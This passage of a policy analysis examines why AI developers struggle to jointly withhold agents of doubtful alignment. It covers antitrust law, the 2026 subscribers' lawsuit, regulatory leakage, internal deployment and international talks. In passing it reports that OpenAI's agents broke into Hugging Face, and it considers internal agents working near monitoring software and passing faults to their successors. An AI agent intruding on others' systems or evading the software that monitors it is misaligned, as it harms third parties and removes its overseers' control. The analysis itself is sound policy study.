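Such agreements seem to work better when a government backs them. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose sanctions.

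### Whether developers have ever jointly withheld an agent

No known agreement among frontier developers has required them to withhold a particular agent. OpenAI acted alone when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, while Google was preparing or releasing its Gemini 4 models. The closest precedent is the Seoul commitments of 2024, but each company set its own risk threshold, and no company's promise depended on the others keeping theirs. The declarations of September 2026 expressed more alarm than the Seoul text but committed the companies to less.

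Agreements to hold back together are difficult partly because developers have different agents. If OpenAI had asked Google to join it in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the two would have had to decide which unreleased Gemini model was equivalent, without a measure that both accepted. A limit on all models above some level of capability, like the one Pachocki proposes, would avoid this problem, but nobody has set one.

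OpenAI would also have had to tell a competitor about an unreleased product and ask it to delay one of its own. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages developers from working together on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

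## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

American antitrust law allows a developer to hold back any agent on its own, but it may prohibit two developers from agreeing to do so. The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade illegal. The Supreme Court has said this "cannot mean what it says", because every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints.

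A claimant must first show an agreement. An unwritten understanding is enough, and judges can infer one from the circumstances. But companies that act alike without agreeing to don't break section 1, even if each expects the others to follow. Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* describes a case in which publishers said they let Google use their content in exchange for search traffic. The judge found no such deal because "an expectation is not an agreement". Google and the publishers weren't rivals, but the same distinction protects a developer that pauses in the hope that others will too.

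Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without studying the market, because such agreements almost always harm competition. Price-fixing is the usual example. Courts judge the rest by the "rule of reason", examining each agreement's actual effect on competition. In an early case, from 1711, a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The court upheld the promise because it covered only a limited time and area and made bakeries easier to sell.

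A promise to delay products looks hard to defend under either approach. A cartel harms customers by giving them less than competition would, and rivals who agree to release their models later do the same, whatever their motive. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow down as a restriction on output. An agreement whose sole purpose was to restrict output would be illegal per se, and a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. An agreement to fund safety research jointly, while each company sets its own timetable, would look very different. So would an agreement to share safety findings, which gives each developer more information and leaves it free to compete.

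### The engineers' safety defence

The leading case on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to compete on price for a job. Clients had to pick an engineer first, largely on reputation, and discuss the fee afterwards. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to bid too low and then do inferior work, which would endanger the public.

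The trial court never examined whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't have to. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Whether competition is desirable is a question for Congress, which has exempted some industries, including farm cooperatives and insurance. The Court added that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the statute, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm.

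Five of the eight justices who took part supported this reasoning. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban on bidding was illegal but wanted to leave open whether courts could ever consider benefits other than competition when they judge a profession's rules. In a 2021 case about limits on benefits for college athletes, the Supreme Court again said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

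This reasoning would exclude the developers' best argument for a joint hold. In the previous section's example with a 2% chance of misalignment, holding back together spares each developer an expected loss of $4 billion. A court that followed the engineers' case would consider what customers lost by going without the new agents, but not the catastrophe the developers were trying to avoid.

The engineers banned competitive bidding on every project, however simple, whereas developers might hold back only agents that failed a particular test. The Court also assumed that competition improves safety as well as price, because buyers care about both. That assumption is weaker for a misaligned agent, which could mostly harm people who never bought it. But the Court knew that defective products can injure the public at large and still refused to make an exception. A lower court would probably feel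 bound by that refusal.

Developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. If customers can't tell a safe agent from a dangerous one, a common test would help them compare, and careful developers could use good test results to win business. A footnote in the engineers' case leaves room for safety restraints that have no anticompetitive effect and are reasonably connected to protecting the public. The argument about helping competition is much stronger for a test than for a pause, because a pause gives customers nothing to compare.

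### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of a subscription.

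The subscribers' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The subscribers also cite the July letter from AI company staff, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The subscribers object to a private agreement that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law doesn't let competitors decide among themselves that competition is "too dangerous". Their argument is essentially the rule from the engineers' case.

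SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate the company from the others. The ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an agreement, and the case was still a proposed class action.

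On the public evidence, the claim looks weak. A company can admit evaluators, as Altman promised, without any agreement. Nobody announced a shared limit or date, and Google kept releasing new models. The July letter asked the government to act, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government. If the case gets far enough that the companies have to hand over documents, any private messages about release dates would make the claim much stronger.

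Even a doubtful antitrust claim can discourage an agreement, because successful claimants receive three times their losses. Take the two developers in the assurance game, who put the chance of misalignment at 2%, and suppose that subscribers could prove losses of $1 billion if both held back. Each developer would owe $1.5 billion if they split the trebled damages equally. If each gave the subscribers an even chance of winning, holding back together would cost it an expected $0.75 billion. It would still prefer that to releasing alone, which costs $1 billion, but it would have to be about 92% confident that the other would hold back, compared with 75% without the threat of a lawsuit. If it thought the subscribers had more than a two-thirds chance of winning, it would release its agent even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

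### What the officials say

Amodei asked the government to mediate between developers, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The legal analysis on Mondaq collects the reactions of two current and two former officials. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow companies to cooperate on safety, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Lina Khan, a former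 FTC chair, said existing laws already covered dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

All four rejected or doubted the need for an exemption, but none of them said in the remarks quoted there that a joint slowdown would be legal. In April, before the essay appeared, the division's acting head at the time, Omeed Assefi, told Semafor that it was monitoring information-sharing and collaboration among AI companies (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

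Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint delay would also spare the leading developers from competing with each other's next models. But this benefit to the developers doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

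### Ways to get permission

A company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue over it. The department answers in a business review letter, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. This process suits a specific agreement, such as a plan among AI developers to share test results, and the developers could change the plan if officials objected. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop the developers' subscribers from suing.

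New guidance could help every developer at once. It wouldn't bind courts, though it could persuade them. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, a statement Woodward alluded to when discussing AI safety. That statement would be a good model for guidance on sharing reports of misaligned behaviour or ways to detect it, but it doesn't cover agreements about the speed of development. *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and had issued none by July.

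Only Congress can reliably protect a joint pause from antitrust liability, by passing an exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to weigh the effects of joint research rather than condemn it outright, and it can limit damages to the claimant's actual losses. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the act's protection only partial for agreements to slow down.

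Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a new exemption but wanted guidance or letters. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that, after the engineers' case, the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition. If that is right, guidance can clarify which safety work is harmless but can't make a harmful restraint legal. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

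European law is a little more open to such arguments. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans anticompetitive agreements, but it exempts those that promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition. A hold that included every frontier developer would have trouble meeting the last condition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case is an imperfect precedent because that agreement made the products worse for the public, but it shows that the Commission will punish rivals who jointly hold back a technology.

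### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

No court is known to have ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the grades in this table are estimates.

| Agreement | Likely treatment in an American court | Legal risk | Effect on an agent of doubtful alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety test results | Weigh the effects | Low | Rivals learn of the danger but may still release |
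| Adopt a common test | Weigh the effects | Low to moderate | Results become comparable, but a failure has no set consequence |
| Release only models that pass the test | Probably weigh the effects, possibly condemn outright | High | An agent that fails stays off the market |
| Fix a joint release date | Probably condemn outright | Very high | Every agent stays off the market until that date |

Sharing results is safest if developers leave out their release plans and the commercial abilities of unreleased models, which rivals could use to coordinate.

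A common test carries more antitrust risk if the largest developers design it to suit themselves. An independent body would reduce that risk if it let smaller companies take part and published its reasons.

Making release conditional on the test is the hardest case. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association tested gas burners for safety, and gas companies allegedly refused to supply gas for burners without the association's seal. The Supreme Court let the maker of a rejected burner sue, but courts have since become more willing to weigh the effects of such arrangements. Developers that applied the test only to their own models would not shut out rivals, but they would still be agreeing to withhold products from customers. Amodei's idea of common limits is close to this kind of agreement.

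Of the agreements to slow down, a joint release date would be the hardest to defend under antitrust law, because it would delay agents that had passed every test along with those that had failed. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install them only on a uniform date. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

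### Deterrent or excuse

Antitrust law deters the strongest kinds of coordination between developers, but not all coordination. Developers can share evidence of misalignment and probably agree on how to test for it. They start to face legal risk when they agree to keep agents that fail a test off the market, which is also when an agreement would start to restrain deployment.

Antitrust law probably explains only part of why developers have not agreed to hold back agents together, since some leading developers have made no specific promise to slow down at all. Developers that do want such an agreement could propose its terms to the Justice Department. They could also ask Congress to impose the same limit on everyone, because a company that holds back an agent to comply with a statute is not colluding.

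## Deployment outside the reach of the rules

Even a limit that Congress imposed on every American developer would apply only to those developers and to the activities it covered. Leakage is the movement of a restrained activity to places, actors or forms of use that the restraint doesn't reach. The term comes from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push steelmaking, and its emissions, into another. When a company moves to take advantage of weaker rules, lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage.

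An agent of doubtful alignment can be deployed despite a restraint in four ways. Its developer can withhold it from one market and sell it in others. The developer can move its company or its computing elsewhere. Somebody else can supply a comparable model, perhaps by publishing it for anyone to download. Or the developer can keep the agent for its own use. Which of these are possible depends on what the law applies to.

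| What the law attaches to | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of sale | The EU's AI Act | Sales elsewhere, and much of a developer's own use |
| Origin of the developer or its technology | The US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 | Foreign developers that don't need American technology |
| Place and means of training | Controls on chips and data centres | Finished models, which need far less computing power to run |
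| Place of harm | Tort law and laws against hacking | Anything that hasn't caused harm yet, and defendants abroad who ignore the court |

### Selling in other markets

In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year, though Europeans could use it on Macs. The obstacle was the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open themselves to rivals. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) claims that regulators' reading of the act would give any rival assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device. Apple had offered to build a safer intermediary and phase it in over 18 months. eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* quotes the European Commission's spokesman replying that the Commission "won't give any exemptions". The case shows that a company can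 keep a product out of one market and still release it in others, although this dispute wasn't about alignment.

The opposite view is that large markets export their rules, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". Companies can't afford to leave the European market, and they find one version of a product cheaper than two, so they follow European rules everywhere. If the same happened with AI agents, a strict European standard could keep an agent of doubtful alignment out of use in Texas.

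*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU. The top-ranked model was late to the EU only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived after 71 days, though European software developers had access from the start. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing in either market.

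Companies seldom stay out of Europe. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases there mainly to regulation, chiefly data-protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but its data end before August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing the act's rules on general-purpose models.

These figures don't show the second step, that European rules changed what Americans received. That step looks weaker for AI than for cars, for example. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can easily refuse European accounts, so it doesn't need to withdraw the model everywhere. The Brussels effect should be stronger for work that a developer does once for all its markets, such as training and safety testing.

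Disclosure rules have effects abroad more easily than any other kind of rule. European law requires OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is dated the day before the model's release and is available worldwide. By contrast, a European order to withdraw Astra would have left it on sale in the United States.

European officials also depend on developers wanting to do business in the EU. At a hearing in May, the head of the EU's AI Office said that Anthropic would come under its jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A developer that gave up the EU market would mostly escape that jurisdiction, although the AI Act also covers some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

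### Moving the company or its computing

Companies do sometimes move to another country, as the AI agent start-up Manus did in 2025 when it moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. The move followed American scrutiny of its funding rather than any safety rule, and Manus built its agents on other companies' models, so the case is weak evidence of what a frontier developer would do.

There is much better evidence that computing moves. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but until November 2026 the controls covered shipments, not rentals. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) explains that Chinese companies unable to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in South-East Asian data centres. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by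 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. She also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, though this claim rests on one person's research, published on social media.

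The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to restrict remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other listed countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving such companies. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence.

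The rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, so a Chinese developer can't escape it by renting data-centre capacity in Malaysia instead of Singapore. A customer might still evade the rule by hiding who owns it, so chip suppliers have to keep records of how data centres check their customers. The Tech Portal reports that Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity ahead of the rule.

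The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a typical rate in training, 750 of them would take about 13 months to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. A developer who rents fewer chips than the limit therefore could not train a frontier model on them.

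It does much less to stop anyone from using a finished model. The same 750 chips would fill more than 90 eight-chip servers, each able to run many of the large downloadable models. Carlsmith identified this weakness in Aschenbrenner's proposal to control chips. The November rule also formally abolished an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting certain model weights.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

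Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, and later restore it with new safeguards, because users accessed the model through computers that Anthropic controlled and nobody else had a copy.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Each user has a complete working copy and can run it privately, share it or train away its safeguards. A recall order could make websites remove the file and law-abiding businesses stop using it, but it would not delete private copies. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority blocked the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but Italians could still download the weights of its models and run them without DeepSeek's servers.

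The EU's rules formally cover such models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that a foreign developer that places a model on the European market must appoint a representative there, and that a model loses its open-source exemption once it crosses the threshold for systemic risk. But CEPS argues from DeepSeek's case that a representative can't control copies of a model. It would rather the EU build its capacity to test dangerous models than write another law.

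Amodei also stresses that nobody can recall a published model, though The Decoder reports that he denies wanting a ban on open weights. He accepts that open models also help defenders, but he thinks attackers have a large advantage in biology. His company sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, but he is right that published models can't be recalled.

### How long a hold by the leaders could matter

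If the leading developers withheld an agent, an open-weight model of similar ability would eventually appear. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lag the leading models by about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

Both figures have limits. A general measure of capability can hide a longer lag in a particular skill, such as working unsupervised for days, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests, so that the models look closer to the frontier than they are. The institute's figure covers only one field. A lag counted from public release also leaves out the time a leader keeps a model to itself. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, which would have added four months to the lag.

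If followers keep improving at their present speed, a hold keeps a given level of ability off the open market only for the length of the hold or the lag, whichever is shorter. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model is shorter than either estimate of the lag. The 17 months of safety research in Gan's scenario are longer than both, so an equivalent open model would be available for the last 10 to 13 of those months. To keep that level of ability off the open market for the full 17 months, followers would have to slow to between 24% and 41% of their present speed.

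A hold might slow the followers too. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says that Chinese developers stay close partly through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Outsiders can't easily collect the outputs of an unreleased agent. The lag measured while leaders sell their best models may therefore be shorter than the lag during a hold, though nobody knows by how much.

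A few months can also be useful without progress on alignment. Companies could use a withheld model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a comparable one. This would help against misaligned agents as well as criminals, since both exploit the same weaknesses. It would not make the open model that arrived later more likely to be aligned.

### Agents that stay inside the company

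Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described an internal Anthropic model that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release. The information came from one of the risk reports that Anthropic commits to in its own policy. In the same report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

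A rule about public release has no effect on a model that its developer uses only internally. To restrain a developer, a rule must remove the gain from deployment, and much of that gain may come from internal use. If $2 billion of the $3 billion in the earlier example came from customers and $1 billion from faster research, a ban on release would leave the $1 billion from research. It would also free the chips that would have served customers, and the developer could use them to run more copies of the agent internally.

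Existing laws do cover internal use to some extent.

| Law or proposal | How it treats internal use | Disclosure | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The safety framework must address catastrophic risks from it | Confidential summaries to the state; incident reports | None |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful for a model that never goes on the market | Documents and incidents, for models on the market | Doubtful |
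| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Covers it expressly | Incident reports | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Amodei's outline (proposed) | Requires a risk assessment when training or internal use begins | Serious incidents in public, with sensitive details for evaluators or regulators | An agency could block the model's training or use |

SB 53 defines deployment more narrowly than Carlsmith does. Under the law, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone outside the company, and only then must it publish a report on it. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The state may know more about an unreleased agent than the public does, but the law gives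 it no power to halt the agent's work.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. A recital in the AI Act, which guides how courts read it, suggests that purely internal use doesn't count as placing a model on the market if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that writes the code for next year's commercial model is a hard case, because the Commission could argue that its work is essential to a product, and the developer could answer that no customer depends on it yet. The code of practice's rules on development apply chiefly to models that providers plan to place on the market.

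The proposed laws would close more of the gap. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks that two of Amodei's principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. Such a requirement would cover the largest number of doubtful agents, because every agent is trained before anyone can use it.

Internal deployment is safer than public release in some respects. The developer can watch every copy, limit what each one can reach and switch them all off, and there are no customers to remove safeguards. An agent used by a few thousand employees also meets a narrower range of inputs than one used by millions of strangers. But an internal agent may work close to the company's most valuable systems, including the weights of other models and the software that monitors agents. If it helps to train its successor, it could pass on its faults before any outside examiner has seen either model.

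### Attempts at an international agreement

Governments could reduce leakage between countries by adopting the same rules. The United States and China took a small step toward this at a summit in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

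The channel would be useful if an American agent broke into Chinese infrastructure as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because Washington could quickly say that it hadn't ordered an attack. However, the channel would help only after an agent had got out. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking how the text defines an incident and who would answer at each end.

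President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US treasury secretary as saying that neither country would launch a major military operation without a human being involved. That limits one especially dangerous use of AI, but it doesn't require either country to withhold an agent from companies or laboratories, and the article mentions no means of verification. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

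Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

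The first guardrail nearly requires evidence of alignment, or at least of control, but the announcement doesn't specify what must happen to an agent that lacks it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants leaders to sign at a summit in November 2027. He has also warned that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

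The countries most willing to sign a binding agreement on AI safety have few of the developers. Before the UN General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the American midterm elections, through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but said it would take time.

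Chip controls are further along than any of these agreements, and they could support a restraint on deployment. They slow the developers who are behind, which gives the leaders more time in which delaying deployment would matter. If American developers use that time to build faster, the controls add nothing to safety. The controls also contain no safety test, and a Chinese developer that has enough chips may use them as it likes.

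Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. These aims conflict somewhat. The November chip rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The controls may still give China a reason to bargain. They have also been uneven. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped.

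### Does leakage defeat national rules?

Opponents of a national rule can argue that it would only change who deploys the agent. If American developers held back, a foreign company or an anonymous group with downloaded weights would deploy it instead, probably with weaker safeguards. The careful developers would then lose their lead, and the rule would not have prevented the harm.

The usual reply is that very few companies can build the strongest agents. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier and one Chinese company. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership likewise says Chinese developers have excellent researchers but too little computing power. Anthropic benefits from controls on its Chinese rivals, so its account deserves some caution. The number of companies at the frontier may also be rising, since DePue names four Chinese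 companies, though his claim doesn't show that all four have reached it.

For now the reply is convincing about American rules, because most of the companies that can build the strongest agents are subject to the US government, which could bind them all with a single law. It is much less convincing about a rule in Britain or the EU, which can keep an agent off the local market while its developer deploys it elsewhere. The reply also doesn't rule out a secret government project. Anthropic suggests in its statement on open-weight models that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. A law about sale or publication would not cover such a model in any country.

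Leakage also matters less if less capable agents are not dangerous. If only the newest models have the advanced capability that Carlsmith's argument requires, an American rule covering training and internal use could delay the danger until the followers catch up. On current estimates, that would take four to seven months, or longer if the rule kept followers from copying the outputs of newer American models and the chip controls worked.

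## Political support for binding rules, 2023 to 2026

An American law on training and internal use would bind most of the companies that can build the strongest agents, but Congress would have to pass it. Some people expect accidents to create the political will to do so. They argue that if AI improves gradually, early and limited failures will alarm people into acting before AI is able to cause a catastrophe.

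Ben Garfinkel said in 2020 that if progress is gradual and misaligned objectives are a real problem, people should see signs of this well before the problem becomes unmanageable. They would then "presumably or hopefully" stop building systems that kept failing in the same confusing way, and they would have time to work on a solution.

Carlsmith thinks relying on this is overoptimistic, for three reasons. First, people can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. Second, more capable agents will give fewer warnings, and people might then conclude that the early failures came from a lack of intelligence and that progress had fixed them. Third, some developers will continue regardless, because they think the danger is small or are willing to accept it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that nearly every careful person in the field will one day know that the agents in use are prone to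 seek power, and that they will be used anyway.

He does expect serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. His doubt is whether these would be enough.

In Tan's model of a race, a warning shot likewise changes little unless it leads to a cost that falls on the deployer alone, such as liability. It could even speed up the race by raising the saviour premium. If an accident convinced the developer in the earlier example that a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, its premium for going first would double from $30 billion to $60 billion. So if Tan is right, a warning shot helps mainly by producing binding rules.

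### Three years of statements, bills and laws

Politicians took up the subject before any serious accident had happened. The table separates what bound developers from what didn't.

| Date | Event | Kind | Did it bind frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Order | Yes, until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Statement | No |
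| May 2024 | EU adopts the AI Act | Law | Yes, from August 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Bill, vetoed | No |
| July 2025 | Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws | Vote on a bill | No, but states stayed free to act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Law | Yes, from January 2026 |
| December 2025 | President Trump's order against state AI laws | Order | No, it directs federal agencies |
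| July 2026 | EU postpones its high-risk duties | Law | Leaves the rules on general-purpose models in force |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Statement | No |

Biden's order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It relied on an existing defence production law, so Congress didn't have to vote. That also made it easy to undo, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

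Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed the order. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which described problems of control and alignment as a source of substantial risk but included no specific requests of developers.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly as a product-safety law for particular uses of AI. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are Europe's best legal tool against an agent of doubtful alignment. Legislators added them during the negotiations, prompted by the success of ChatGPT rather than by an accident.

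California nearly adopted a much stronger rule. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered a developer's own use of such a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, so it would have reached most internal deployment. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law based on a model's size and cost could give people a false sense of security and miss smaller, specialised models.

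Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the duties to publish and report but had no such ban. New York's RAISE Act likewise lost its ban on its way into law. Both states had enough political support to require disclosure, but not enough to pass a ban.

Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed its own version on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since a compromise had just collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, voted to remove it. Many of the objections were about children's safety, musicians' rights and the powers of the states rather than misaligned agents.

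Supporters of preemption, which means federal law overriding state law, kept trying anyway. They failed to attach it to that year's defence bill, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration objected to. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 came into force on schedule.

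In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 months and a year. The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Legislators had negotiated the postponement before the admission, and it left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact.

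### How long the 2026 incidents took to produce a duty

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, which is a reasonable date from which to measure the political response.

| Response | Days after disclosure | New duty for developers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff call for tools to slow automated research | 12 | No |
| The European Commission gains power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models | 17 | No, the 2024 law had set the date |
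| White House Accord | 75 | No |
| California sues OpenAI | 123 | No, unless a court orders one |
| Position on 1 December | 138 | None known |
| RAISE Act takes effect | 169 | Yes, but New York passed it before the break-in |

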